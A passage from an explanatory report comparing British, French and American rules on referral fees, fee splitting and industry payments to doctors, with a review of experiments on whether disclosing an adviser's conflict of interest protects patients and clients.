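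These articles make no exception for cases where the patient knows about the payment. The Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins' official commentary, *Article 19 (article R.4127-19 du code de la santé publique)*, describes the rule as a ban on "clandestine" fee sharing, which might lead a doctor to think that open fee sharing is allowed. But the commentaries are not legal rules, according to the Conseil national's *Code de déontologie médicale* (2021). Disciplinary judges interpret the code under the supervision of the Conseil d'État, and its text bans fee sharing in any form.

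France treats gifts from industry differently. It combines a ban with disclosure, so a drug company can't make a banned gift legal by publishing it. The 1993 anti-gift law forbids doctors to accept benefits from health companies, but it permits some research contracts, hospitality at scientific meetings and support for training, provided the relationship is transparent. Under an earlier version, the penalties were a €75,000 fine and two years in prison, with a possible ban from practice of up to ten years, according to the Conseil national's commentary on article 24. A reform that took effect in October 2020 extended the law to companies whose products the state insurance scheme does not reimburse. Companies must also notify the authorities of permitted benefits in advance and get authorisation for the larger ones.

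### Britain's broad guidance and narrower order

The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses British doctors. Its *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest*, in force since January 2024, forbids them to ask for or accept any fee, gift or other incentive that may affect, or "be seen to affect", how they treat or refer patients. They must not offer such incentives to colleagues either. The rule covers a surgeon who pays a family doctor, whether or not the patient is private. Because it also covers appearances, a doctor who took the money cannot defend himself by showing that he would have chosen the same surgeon anyway.

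The GMC accepts that doctors can't avoid every conflict of interest, and relies on disclosure for those that remain. A doctor who would benefit from an option she proposes must tell the patient so, explain why she proposes it and describe reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. She must also respect the patient's right to a second opinion. These duties go well beyond a sentence about money at the bottom of a form. A patient who hears about a competing clinic as well as the doctor's stake can act on the disclosure by going there instead.

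The guidance also covers solicitors and insurance companies that pay doctors according to how many customers they refer. The GMC reasons that doctors generally lack the expertise to recommend a particular firm, so their main interest in such a scheme is financial. It says doctors "should not" accept these fees, which is weaker than the "must not" it uses for incentives that affect medical referrals.

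Paying or accepting a referral commission could also be prosecuted under the Bribery Act 2010, which replaced a 1906 statute on secret commissions. The Act covers private business as well as public office, and makes it a crime to pay or accept a reward for improperly performing a task that someone is expected to perform impartially or in good faith. The maximum sentence is ten years. Choosing a specialist for a patient looks like such a task. But a prosecutor would have to prove impropriety to the criminal standard, which would be harder if the patient had knowingly agreed to the commission. The GMC only has to show that the incentive might have affected the referral, or looked as if it might.

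Private hospitals face more detailed rules, which came out of a competition inquiry. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Private Healthcare Market Investigation Order 2014 explanatory note* lists schemes that rewarded doctors for referrals among the market features that harmed competition. A new hospital may struggle to attract patients by being better or cheaper if its established rival is paying the consultants (senior specialists).

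The CMA's *Private Healthcare Market Investigation Order 2014* therefore bans any hospital scheme that could reasonably be regarded as inducing a doctor to refer private patients to the hospital or treat them there. Both the hospital and the doctor have a duty to refuse such schemes. Its examples include payments based on the number of patients, the share of the doctor's private practice sent to the hospital, or the revenue those patients bring in. Clinic B's 15% commission would be illegal if the clinic were a private hospital, even if the contract required the doctor always to act in the patient's best interests.

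The Order also covers disguised payments like those Mann described in Buffalo, where surgeons overpaid the referring doctor for giving the anaesthetic. A hospital may not induce referrals by paying a doctor more for contracted work than it is reasonably worth. It may rent doctors consulting rooms or provide secretaries, but it must charge fair market value, offer the same terms to every doctor with practising rights there, and publish the prices on its website. It need only publish a description of small benefits such as free coffee and stationery, but if it pays for an annual dinner, it must also publish the cost.

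A doctor may own up to 5% of a private hospital where he practises if he pays the full market price without a loan from the hospital and takes on no obligation to refer patients. The hospital must publish his name and the size of his stake. The Order's original text also required consultants to tell patients about such interests before a first outpatient consultation. The CMA brought that article into force later.

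The 5% limit considerably weakens the incentive. Suppose clinic B makes a profit of $400 on its $2,000 operation. A doctor who owns 5% of the clinic gains $20 from sending a patient there, compared with $300 from the commission. A doctor with an alpha of 2 would then recommend clinic A once it was 52.5% likely to be the better choice, instead of 87.5% under the commission. The stake would be worth as much as the commission only if the clinic made a profit of $6,000 on the patient.

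But the Order does not apply to arrangements between doctors, and it exempts payments to a doctor out of a package fee that the hospital has agreed with the patient or insurer. It therefore does not cover the fee splitting that Mann condemned. Although the CMA regulates the price of a hospital secretary in some detail, the legality of fee splitting in Britain depends on general principles in the GMC's guidance and possibly the Bribery Act.

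Enforcement has been lenient. *The Hospital of St John and St Elizabeth's breach* (Thompson, 2024), a letter from a CMA director, says that a London hospital charged consultants varying prices for rooms, offices and secretaries without publishing the prices. The hospital had been in breach since at least 2018, and had probably never fully complied with the rules, which took effect in 2015. The CMA found out when the hospital's new managers reported the breach in February 2024. It took no formal action because the hospital was already correcting the problem, and gave it until January 2025 to finish. Leniency towards hospitals that report their own breaches is reasonable if it encourages others to come forward, but a breach lasting at least five years suggests that nobody was checking closely.

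Other known cases are similarly modest. The CMA's correspondence with the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital (CMA, 2018) concerned an indemnity policy for consultants, who repaid much less than it cost. In another letter, the CMA found that the London Clinic had failed to publish required details about consultants who held part-time posts there. The CMA's *Private healthcare market investigation* case page lists 91 action plans, published between March 2024 and February 2025, from hospitals in breach of the Order. Those plans were about supplying performance data for patients to compare, so they are not evidence of a campaign against referral incentives.

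### American criminal law and its limits

The main American law, the Anti-Kickback Statute, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully offer, pay, seek or accept anything of value in return for referring a patient for care, or recommending a purchase, that a federal health programme will pay for. The largest such programmes are Medicare, which insures people over 65 and some disabled people, and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. The statute applies to anyone, including salespeople and brokers. Several federal appeals courts have held that a payment is illegal if even one of its purposes was to induce referrals, so a surgeon could not defend the payment to Mann's overpaid anaesthetist by showing that he did give the ether.

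Such a broad crime would also cover a lot of ordinary business, so the government has defined safe harbours, arrangements that it will not prosecute if they meet every condition. They cover employees' wages, for example, and rent at fair market value. Another safe harbour protects services that refer patients to doctors. The service may charge doctors a fee, but the fee must be the same for all of them, reflect only the cost of running the service, and not depend on how many patients each one gets. The service therefore gains nothing by favouring one doctor. It must also tell the patient how it chose the doctor and whether the doctor paid to take part, so here American law requires disclosure as well as limiting the payment.

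The Stark law restricts self-referral. A doctor may not send Medicare patients for certain services, such as laboratory tests, scans and hospital care, to a business with which the doctor or a close relative has a financial relationship, unless an exception applies. The penalties are civil, and the business must return what Medicare paid. The government does not need to prove improper intent, so the law suits cases in which motives are hard to prove, but it also punishes honest paperwork mistakes.

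For patients outside the federal programmes, the rules depend largely on the state. Illinois has one of the broader bans, described in the Illinois Chiropractic Society's *The Fee Splitting Prohibition In Illinois*. Section 22.2 of the state's Medical Practice Act forbids doctors to split a professional fee with anyone, in exchange for a referral "or otherwise", unless the section itself allows it. The ban applies whether or not the patient is insured.

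In Illinois, two health professionals who treat the same patient may divide the fee if the patient knows fully about the division and each share is in proportion to the work done and responsibility taken. A surgeon who tells a patient that 25% of the bill will go to her family doctor meets only the first condition if the family doctor just wrote a letter. With the patient's consent, they may therefore use an open version of the joint bill, which the American College of Surgeons once opposed, but they may not pay a commission. The AMA's current opinion is less detailed, though it also allows doctors to receive a share of a health care organisation's revenue where the law permits.

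Illinois also bans some percentage payments to businesses that never treat anyone. A doctor can't pay a share of fees for marketing, or for a place in a provider network or on a list of preferred providers. Courts refuse to enforce such contracts, and according to the Chiropractic Society, cases usually arise when one side accuses the other of breaking the agreement. The refusal to enforce them partly solves the problem that defeated the Buffalo medical society, which was that both doctors gained from secrecy. If a surgeon can stop paying and the family doctor can't sue, the two have less reason to trust each other.

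### The Medicare brokers

The largest current American case about paid advice involves insurance brokers. Medicare customers can choose a private plan, called Medicare Advantage, instead of government coverage. The plans are complicated, and about a third of people who join one use a broker, according to Healthcare Dive. One brokerage, eHealth, assured customers that its advisers would find a plan to match their needs "no matter the carrier", according to Fortune (2025).

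The Department of Justice's *The United States Files False Claims Act Complaint* (1 May 2025) alleges that the insurers Aetna, Elevance Health and Humana paid hundreds of millions of dollars in kickbacks to the brokers eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote between 2016 and at least 2021. The brokers allegedly steered customers to the insurers that paid most, whether or not the plans suited the customers. They also allegedly rewarded agents for selling those plans, set up teams that could sell nothing else, and at times refused to sell the plans of insurers that did not pay enough.

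Medicare's rules allow insurers to pay brokers a commission for each customer, up to a limit, so the brokers advising these customers always had a financial interest. As with the two clinics, equal commissions would have given brokers no reason to favour any insurer, but the alleged payments would have given them a reason to prefer some over others.

The complaint also alleges that Aetna and Humana threatened to withhold payments unless the brokers enrolled fewer disabled people, whom the insurers expected to be less profitable. The brokers allegedly responded by turning disabled customers down or directing them elsewhere. A customer could hardly have detected this, because someone who never hears about a suitable plan can't ask why the broker left it out.

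The insurers deny the allegations, and the defendants have raised a legal objection that doesn't depend on the facts. The Anti-Kickback Statute covers payments connected with an "item" or "service". *Defendants' Motion for Partial Reconsideration*, filed in April 2026, argues that a health plan, or enrolment in one, is neither. If that is right, the statute would make it a crime to pay someone for steering a Medicare patient to a particular scanner, but not for steering her to the insurer that decides which scanners she can use. That would be an odd result, though courts read criminal statutes narrowly and Congress could have named health plans.

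The judge had already rejected the argument. On 25 March 2026 she allowed the government's main claims to go ahead and dismissed only a claim for unjust enrichment, Mondaq reported. In *The United States' Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Partial Reconsideration* (2026), the Department of Justice maintains that she understood the defendants correctly in her 42-page opinion. In May the two sides were working towards a deadline of 26 May 2027 for gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Statement* (2026). The allegations have not yet been tried, and in late July the two sides were still arguing about which early documents to make public, according to the Department of Justice's *The United States' Partial Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Unseal* (2026).

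The case began in 2021, when Andrew Shea, an insider, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The government can win three times its losses, so the reward can be large enough to give someone who knows about a secret payment a strong reason to reveal it. Neither the patients in Buffalo nor the customers of a London hospital had that. The government later took over Shea's central claims. The Department of Justice's *Notice of the United States' Consent to Dismissal of Non-Intervened Claims* (2026) records that the government agreed in June 2026 to let him drop the rest, including claims involving another insurer, WellCare.

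Some defendants in other cases have argued that the Constitution does not allow private people to sue for the government. Most district courts have disagreed, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), but one judge in Florida accepted the argument. The federal appeals court that covers Florida has now rejected an appointments clause challenge to such suits, as reported in Law360's *11th Circ. Rules Qui Tam Provisions Don't Violate Constitution*. Even with private suits, enforcement is slow. The parties will still be collecting evidence in 2027 about payments that allegedly began in 2016.

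### What the payment registers cover

France and the United States both require companies to report payments to doctors for publication in a national database. The American register, Open Payments, has been online since 2014. Makers of drugs, medical devices and medical supplies must report payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, including meals, consulting fees and research money. More recent data also cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. The companies must also report ownership stakes held by doctors and their close relatives. Very small payments are exempt unless their total for the year is large enough.

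The French register, Transparence Santé, stems from a 2011 law passed after the scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' hearts. Companies must publish their agreements with health professionals, the payments made under those agreements, and other benefits worth €10 or more. The register covers more types of recipient than the American one, including students, patient groups, learned societies and media companies.

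Britain has relied on the drug industry to publish its own payments, through a scheme called Disclosure UK. The GMC tells doctors they "should" cooperate with such schemes, but doctors have been able to keep their names out of the published data. A 2022 Act gave ministers the power to make companies publish payments.

These registers list payments from companies that make products, so they are not designed to reveal referral commissions. If a surgeon pays a family doctor $300 for referring a patient, neither has to report it to Open Payments or Transparence Santé, and they are unlikely to volunteer it because the payment is probably illegal. The notices that the CMA requires on British hospital websites are more relevant, because they show which doctors own part of the hospital or hold a paid part-time post there. But a patient or researcher has to check each hospital's website separately.

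### Payments that escape

Private payment is the largest gap in American federal law. If a patient pays clinic B herself, neither the Anti-Kickback Statute nor the Stark law applies, and state law determines whether the doctor's $300 is legal. A 2018 federal law extended the kickback ban to privately insured patients, but only for laboratories, addiction treatment centres and recovery homes. The French code and the GMC's guidance apply no matter who pays, so in this respect the United States is more tolerant.

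An employer can also get referrals without paying a commission. American hospitals have bought many doctors' practices, and federal rules let an employer require its doctors to refer patients within the organisation. The requirement must be in writing, and it does not apply if the patient prefers another provider, the insurer chooses one, or the doctor judges that the referral is not in the patient's medical interest. The hospital may not pay by the referral, but it can pay a good salary to a doctor whose job includes referring patients internally. French doctors may not accept productivity pay that compromises their independence. In Britain, the GMC forbids doctors to influence a patient's choice for the employer's benefit and requires them to disclose the employer's interest in a provider they suggest. Proving a breach would be difficult in either country, since a doctor may honestly think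 the colleagues she knows are the best choice.

In the United States, exceptions to the Stark law let doctors own some of the businesses they refer patients to. The most important exception allows them to provide many tests and treatments within their own practices. A doctor who refers a Medicare patient to the practice's own MRI, CT or PET scanner can keep the profit, but must tell the patient in writing that she can go elsewhere and give her a list of other suppliers nearby. In 2010 Congress largely closed the exception for doctor-owned hospitals to new ones, but let existing ones continue if they limited their growth and disclosed their owners to patients and the public.

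The table shows the rules for the most common payments. "Disclosed" means that the payer may make the payment but must tell the patient or publish it.

| Payment | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission for a referral | Banned | Banned | Banned in federal programmes; otherwise depends on the state |
| Division of a fee for shared work | No specific ban | Banned between specialties, with separate rules for incorporated practices | Depends on the state; disclosed in Illinois, and must match the work |
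| Doctor's stake in a hospital or scanner | Disclosed; limited to 5% in private hospitals | Banned if it rewards prescriptions or sales of products | Banned for many Medicare services, with exceptions, some disclosed |
| Drug company's fees and hospitality | Disclosed through an industry scheme; inducements banned | Banned with exceptions, which are disclosed | Disclosed; banned if meant to buy federally funded prescriptions |
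| Salary from an employer that wants referrals kept in-house | Employer's interest disclosed | Banned if it compromises independence | Allowed on conditions; no general duty to disclose |

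## Do people discount advice once they know the adviser is paid?

Britain, France and the United States all let doctors keep some financial ties on condition that the patient or the public can find out about them. A patient who learns of such a tie is supposed to give the doctor's advice less weight. She also has to discount it by roughly the right amount, because ignoring good advice can hurt her as much as following bad advice.

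That is hard even in the simple case of the two clinics, because the patient doesn't know the doctor's alpha. Suppose he recommends clinic B and tells her about the $300. If his alpha is 1, he would have recommended B whatever he thought of clinic A, so she learns nothing from his advice. If his alpha is 2, he recommends B unless A is at least 87.5% likely to be the better choice, so she learns a little. If his alpha is 10, the cutoff is 57.5%, and his advice is nearly as good as an unpaid doctor's.

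### The coin jars

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how well people discount advice when they know the adviser is paid. Some students estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, and others advised them. According to Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, 147 students took part, and the six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. An adviser examined each jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value on a form. The experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator, who then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

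Estimators could earn $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, which gave them reason to be honest. The others earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Only some of these advisers' forms carried a note, in large bold type, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

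| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

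Estimators did discount the advice more when they saw the note disclosing the conflict. Their average estimate was $6.02 below the average suggestion with the note, compared with $3.35 without it. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, which was more than the extra discount of $2.67.

The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess of the estimators who saw the note was almost exactly right. Their individual guesses were the least accurate, though, because some were far too high and others far too low. The increase in their errors is statistically significant. The fall in their earnings just misses the usual threshold for significance, and the extra discount could be due to chance.

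The experiment was also flawed because even honest advisers tended to undervalue the jars, so a little exaggeration could make an adviser's figure more accurate. This probably explains why estimators with secretly conflicted advisers earned almost as much as those with honest ones. Cain therefore recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what the honest advisers privately thought. Estimators would then have earned $2.42 with an honest adviser, $1.89 with one whose conflict was secret and $1.42 with one whose conflict was disclosed. By this measure, the secret conflict reduced their earnings and disclosure reduced them further.

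A second experiment, with 261 people, used four houses near the university instead of jars. Estimators kept the same adviser for all four rounds and had a photograph, a map and details of each house. Some conflicted advisers had to disclose their pay by copying out a sentence about it by hand. Honest advisers suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, and the discount tended to improve their estimates, but Cain reports effects on earnings similar to those in the first experiment.

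### Why the discount is too small

People find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it, which psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment described in the dissertation, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions and offered prizes for accuracy. Before estimating the population of the United States, then 281 million, each student saw a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the figures they had seen, and the warnings made no significant difference.

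These students knew which way the source wanted to push them but not how far. Patients may also see no need to discount their own doctor's advice. Cain cites research in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor. He adds that people tend to think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption. A patient who is sure her doctor would never lie may conclude that the payment is harmless, although a doctor can unknowingly favour a clinic that pays him.

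The second proposed mechanism is a change in the adviser's behavior. An adviser who has warned the client may feel less guilty about misleading her, which Cain and colleagues call moral licensing. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect the client to discount their suggestions. In the coin-jar experiment, conflicted advisers' suggestions were $3.32 above their private estimates without disclosure and $7.10 above with it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines the two motives further.

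Disclosure can therefore increase the bias it warns clients about. A client who had learned from experience how much to discount advice when the adviser's conflict was hidden would still discount too little after a disclosure. The estimators had little chance to learn, because they heard the true value of each jar only in the last three rounds. They did no better in those rounds, but three rounds are too few to show that experience never helps.

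In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy later used coin jars to study advisers with a reputation to protect. They also conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring in medicine, because patients often can't tell afterwards which doctor advised them well.

### Trusting the advice less and following it more

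Clients may also follow advice they no longer trust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired strangers as adviser and chooser. Each chooser could see the full list of prizes for two lotteries, A and B, and picked one. The roll of a die then decided the prize. A was plainly better, since the roll that won its top prize, a $20 voucher, won a chocolate bar in B, and 98% of people in a pre-test preferred A. In the groups with a conflict of interest, the adviser got a roll of the die only if the chooser picked B.

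When the adviser had no conflict of interest, 93% of choosers picked A. When the adviser had a secret conflict, 42% picked B. That rose to 76% when the adviser had to write out a statement that it was in his interest for the chooser to pick B. Advisers recommended B only slightly more often after disclosing, a difference that could be due to chance, so worse advice can't explain most of the increase from 42% to 76%.

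Choosers who were told that the adviser would gain if they picked B, and who were advised to pick it, were less likely to think the adviser had put their interests first. Yet they felt more uncomfortable rejecting the advice and more obliged to help the adviser. The researchers compare this to meeting a beggar in the street. "I gain if you pick B" sounds like "please pick B", and the chooser has to refuse to the adviser's face.

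The result held when the researchers raised the top prize to $50, and when they kept one prize secret from the chooser so that the adviser knew something useful.

| Version of the experiment | Chose the worse lottery, no disclosure | Chose the worse lottery, adviser disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% |
| One prize known only to the adviser | 55% | 82% |
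| Choice made in private | 12% | 42% |
| Choice made in front of the adviser, then reconsidered in private | 21% | 41% |

Choosers were much less likely to stick with B in private. In the last version, 71% of those who had heard a disclosure picked B while the adviser watched, but only 41% stuck with it after the adviser had left. The share who picked B also fell, from 75% to 53%, when the choosers' instructions, rather than the adviser, revealed the conflict. In a further experiment, the share was 77% when the adviser disclosed the conflict, 60% when the instructions did and the adviser knew, and 43% when the instructions did and the adviser didn't know.

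None of this fully removed the pressure. Choosers who decided in private were still more than three times as likely to pick B if the adviser had disclosed the conflict. The experiments on third-party notices had no group without disclosure, so they can't show whether such a notice is better than no disclosure.

The design also limited how much disclosure could help, because in most versions choosers could already see that A was the better lottery. Picking B was not necessarily a mistake. It gave a stranger a prize that he would otherwise have missed, and some people may have thought that worth taking the worse lottery. Sah and colleagues doubt that generosity explains much, since choosers in the first experiment were less pleased with their choice after a disclosure, and many changed their minds once they were alone. A patient would presumably be less willing to give up $200 so that her doctor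 could earn $300.

But she also needs the doctor again next month, and turning down his referral just after he has mentioned the commission can look like an accusation. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) studied this fear in four experiments, three of them with medical scenarios, and found that disclosure can make people worry that rejecting the advice will signal distrust. This pressure may well be weaker with an AI assistant, because ignoring its suggestion offends nobody.

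### Borrowers who discounted too much

People can also overreact to a disclosure. In 2002 the American housing department proposed requiring mortgage brokers to tell borrowers about payments from lenders, including a bonus for arranging a loan at an above-standard interest rate. A broker could keep this bonus or pass it on to the borrower through lower fees. A bank lending directly could make as much from the same loan without having to disclose it.

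*The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004) reports a test of this idea by two economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. They showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two imaginary loans, without telling them that one came from a broker and the other from a direct lender. Three groups each saw a different version of a notice about the broker's payment, and two control groups saw no notice.

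When the broker's loan was cheaper, 0% of one control group and 3% of the other chose the more expensive loan, compared with 16% to 27% of people who saw a notice. About 90% of people in the control groups could identify the cheaper loan, but only 63% to 72% of those who saw a notice could, even though everyone could see the loan costs. Many had apparently mistaken the broker's payment for an extra charge.

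When the loans cost the same, 78% of one control group and 83% of the other said that either loan would do. Only 25% to 30% of those who saw a notice said so. Of those who saw a notice and picked one loan, roughly 75% to 90% picked the direct lender's. The notice therefore favoured the business that did not have to disclose its earnings. A patient could make the same mistake if clinic A paid its own referring doctors a salary and only clinic B's commission appeared on the form.

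Lacko and Pappalardo note that they used shortened forms, so their results apply to borrowers who notice and read the disclosure, which many real borrowers might not do. They also never tested a case in which the broker's loan was the more expensive one, so the experiment shows that a notice can scare people away from a good deal but doesn't measure how often it would protect them from a bad one.

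### What patients do when they find out

Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, found that hospital patients barely reacted when told about their doctors' industry payments. Their randomised experiment included 1,903 patients who had appointments with doctors earning more than $20,000 a year from industry. Some patients received an ordinary appointment reminder. The others also received a letter that disclosed their doctor's payments and described the risks of such ties, the benefits, both or neither.

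The letters did not change how many patients cancelled or missed their appointments. Of the 1,276 eligible patients who attended, 867 answered a survey afterwards. Those who had received a disclosure knew more about their doctor's finances but trusted the doctor and the hospital about as much as those who had not, whether the letter stressed risks or benefits.

The trial could have missed a small change in trust. According to its registration, summarised in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Disclosures in the Real World of Conflicting Interests*, the researchers planned for enough patients to detect a difference of 0.3 points on a trust scale, which is a moderate change. They also measured only trust and attendance, not whether patients questioned a prescription or sought a second opinion. The payments came from drug and device companies, and patients might not have connected them with anything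 the doctor recommended that day. Patients might respond more strongly to a letter saying "this clinic pays your doctor $300 if you go there".

An earlier American trial of mailed disclosure letters also found no overall change in trust, according to *'You feel like you've been duped'*, a British study of how health professionals declare their interests. Patients did become more confident that they could judge how a conflict of interest might affect their care. Among those who still remembered the letter three months later, about a fifth said they trusted the doctor more. The British researchers doubt that this is a good outcome, which seems reasonable if the patients became more confident without becoming better able to judge.

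Loewenstein, Sah and Cain suggest that some patients may see a payment as a sign of the doctor's expertise, assuming that a drug company pays those who know most about its drugs. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, similarly found that a blogger's disclosure made readers more confident in the blogger's expertise and easier to persuade. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure.

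A more basic problem with public registers is that few patients look at them. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, surveyed 2,180 American adults just before Open Payments published its first data in 2014 and again two years later. They used Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, which already published such payments, as a comparison. By 2016 only 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had received money, a figure the register had not raised, and only 13% knew that the information was public. An earlier survey had found that 1.5% of people had used the database, although about 65% of patients were seeing doctors who had taken industry money in the previous year.

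People say they care more than this. In a survey reported in *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, 63.5% of Americans said it was somewhat or very important to know, when choosing a doctor, whether companies had paid for the doctor's dinners or lectures. Respondents had just been told in the question that such benefits can influence prescribing, which probably raised the figure.

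Trust fell slightly after the register opened. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, followed the 1,388 respondents who had kept the same doctor. Their trust in that doctor fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, relative to people in the three states that already published payments. The comparison group had only 144 people, so the estimate depends heavily on a small number of respondents.

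Trust fell whether or not people knew about payments to their own doctor. Kanter and colleagues suggest that critical news coverage may have alarmed patients in general. If so, doctors who had taken no payments lost trust along with those who had, and patients whose doctors were paid by a company had no more reason than other patients to question a prescription.

Payments for referring patients may provoke a much stronger reaction than research money or meals. In *Awareness and Perceptions among Members of a Japanese Cancer Patient Advocacy Group*, 78.1% of respondents said they would lose trust in doctors who took company money for letting their patients join a clinical trial. Only 25% said the same of company-sponsored research in general. The payment for trial patients is close to a referral commission, and the AMA condemns it as one. But the respondents were members of an advocacy group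 answering a questionnaire, and the Pittsburgh choosers show that people can lose trust in an adviser and still follow his advice.

### When a notice helps

Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure protects people. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A client who knows this can ignore the advice. A patient usually faces a doctor who believes what he is saying and may be right, so she needs to know both which clinic the payment favours and how far it has shifted his advice. Cain and Moore's students knew the direction of the bias and still failed to correct for it.

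A notice can avoid this problem by describing the options themselves. The FTC later reported that better mortgage forms, also designed by Lacko and Pappalardo, significantly helped borrowers recognise what a loan would cost. A borrower who can see that one loan costs $500 more than another does not need to work out how a bonus affected the broker's judgement. For the patient choosing between two clinics, a comparison of their prices and results would be more useful than the $300 figure, though surgeons are harder to compare well than loans.

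Disclosure can also make good advice more convincing when the adviser recommends against his own interest. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, studied mostly financial advice. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* summarises their finding that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict, even when the advice was good and served both parties. But in a medical example, disclosure increased trust in a doctor who advised against a test that would have earned him a fee. That reaction is sensible, because if our doctor with an alpha of 2 recommends clinic A even though clinic B pays him $300, he must think A is at least 87.5% likely to be better, and a patient who knows about the money can rely on him more.

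When the doctor recommends B, the patient needs someone else to go to. *Evaluating Open Payments* raises the question of whether patients should respond to the register's figures by changing doctors or ignoring the doctor's advice, and notes that people who don't know how to use information typically ignore it. Sah and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people who can easily get several opinions, and can see which advisers have a conflict of interest, are more likely to follow the advisers who have none. The American rule on scanners owned by a doctor's practice partly meets this need by requiring a list of other suppliers. But if the doctor hands over the list and waits for an answer, a patient who wants to go elsewhere has to reject the doctor's scanner in front of him.

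Rose and colleagues' letters avoided that embarrassment because they reached patients before the appointment, but that was too early to help with any particular recommendation. It would be better for the hospital or insurer to message the patient after the consultation, stating what the doctor earns from the referral, comparing the recommended clinic with others nearby, and letting the patient book any of them without telling the doctor first.

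## Does disclosure change what advisers do, and do bans do better?

Even if patients are bad at discounting paid advice, disclosure could protect them by making doctors turn the money down. Take the doctor with an alpha of 1, who recommends clinic B for its $300 commission although clinic A is worth $200 more to the patient. Suppose the patient now knows about the commission and follows his advice with probability p. Otherwise she goes to clinic A and he earns nothing. His expected gain from recommending B is

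p × ($300 − $200).

When p, the chance that a patient follows the advice, falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the doctor's average gain per patient falls from $90 to $20 and the patients' average loss falls from $180 to $40. Scepticism therefore partly protects patients. But the doctor still gains on average as long as anyone follows his advice, and he loses nothing when a patient ignores it.

Now suppose it costs him something when people see that he takes the money. He may lose patients or the respect of colleagues, or he may simply feel ashamed. Call the dollar value of all this r. He recommends B only if

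p × (commission − alpha × client's loss) > r.

Suppose the commission is $100 and steering a patient costs the adviser $30 (r). If patients follow his advice 90% of the time (p = 0.9), he expects to earn $90 from steering each one, so he keeps doing it. If they follow it only 20% of the time, he expects $20 and stops. If r were above $100, he would stop even if every patient followed his advice. Disclosure therefore works much better if it has consequences for the adviser, because a notice that costs him nothing leaves his incentive in place.

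Clinic B can also respond by offering a larger commission. If p is 0.2, a commission just above $350 makes steering worthwhile again, because a fifth of the extra $150 covers the $30. A fixed r will therefore mostly stop small payments. The doctor might also raise p by pushing his advice harder after disclosing, as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment did.

### Advisers who could refuse

The coin-jar advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can. The client had to estimate how many of the 900 dots in a grid were solid, but saw only nine of the dots. The adviser knew the number, and the client earned $5 for coming within 10 dots of it.

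In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the client guessed too high. In the other two, advisers could choose between a payment of $5 if the client was accurate and $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high.

| Experiment | Result | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict unavoidable | Client's average earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 | Not tested |
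| Conflict avoidable, Pittsburgh residents | Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% | Not tested |
| | Client's average earnings | $0.71 | $1.73 | Not tested |
| Conflict avoidable, university alumni | Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| | Client's average earnings | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

When advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest, disclosure made them exaggerate by an average of 92 dots instead of 29. Their clients seem to have earned less, though that difference could be due to chance. When advisers could refuse the conflict, disclosure roughly halved the number who accepted it, and clients did better.

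The Pittsburgh advisers who accepted the conflict earned about $1.60 more than those who refused it, whether or not they had to disclose it. So disclosure did not make the conflict unprofitable. Some advisers may have refused because they wrongly expected clients to ignore their advice, but most of those who refused gave an ethical reason. In the formula, their refusals look more like a rise in r than a fall in p.

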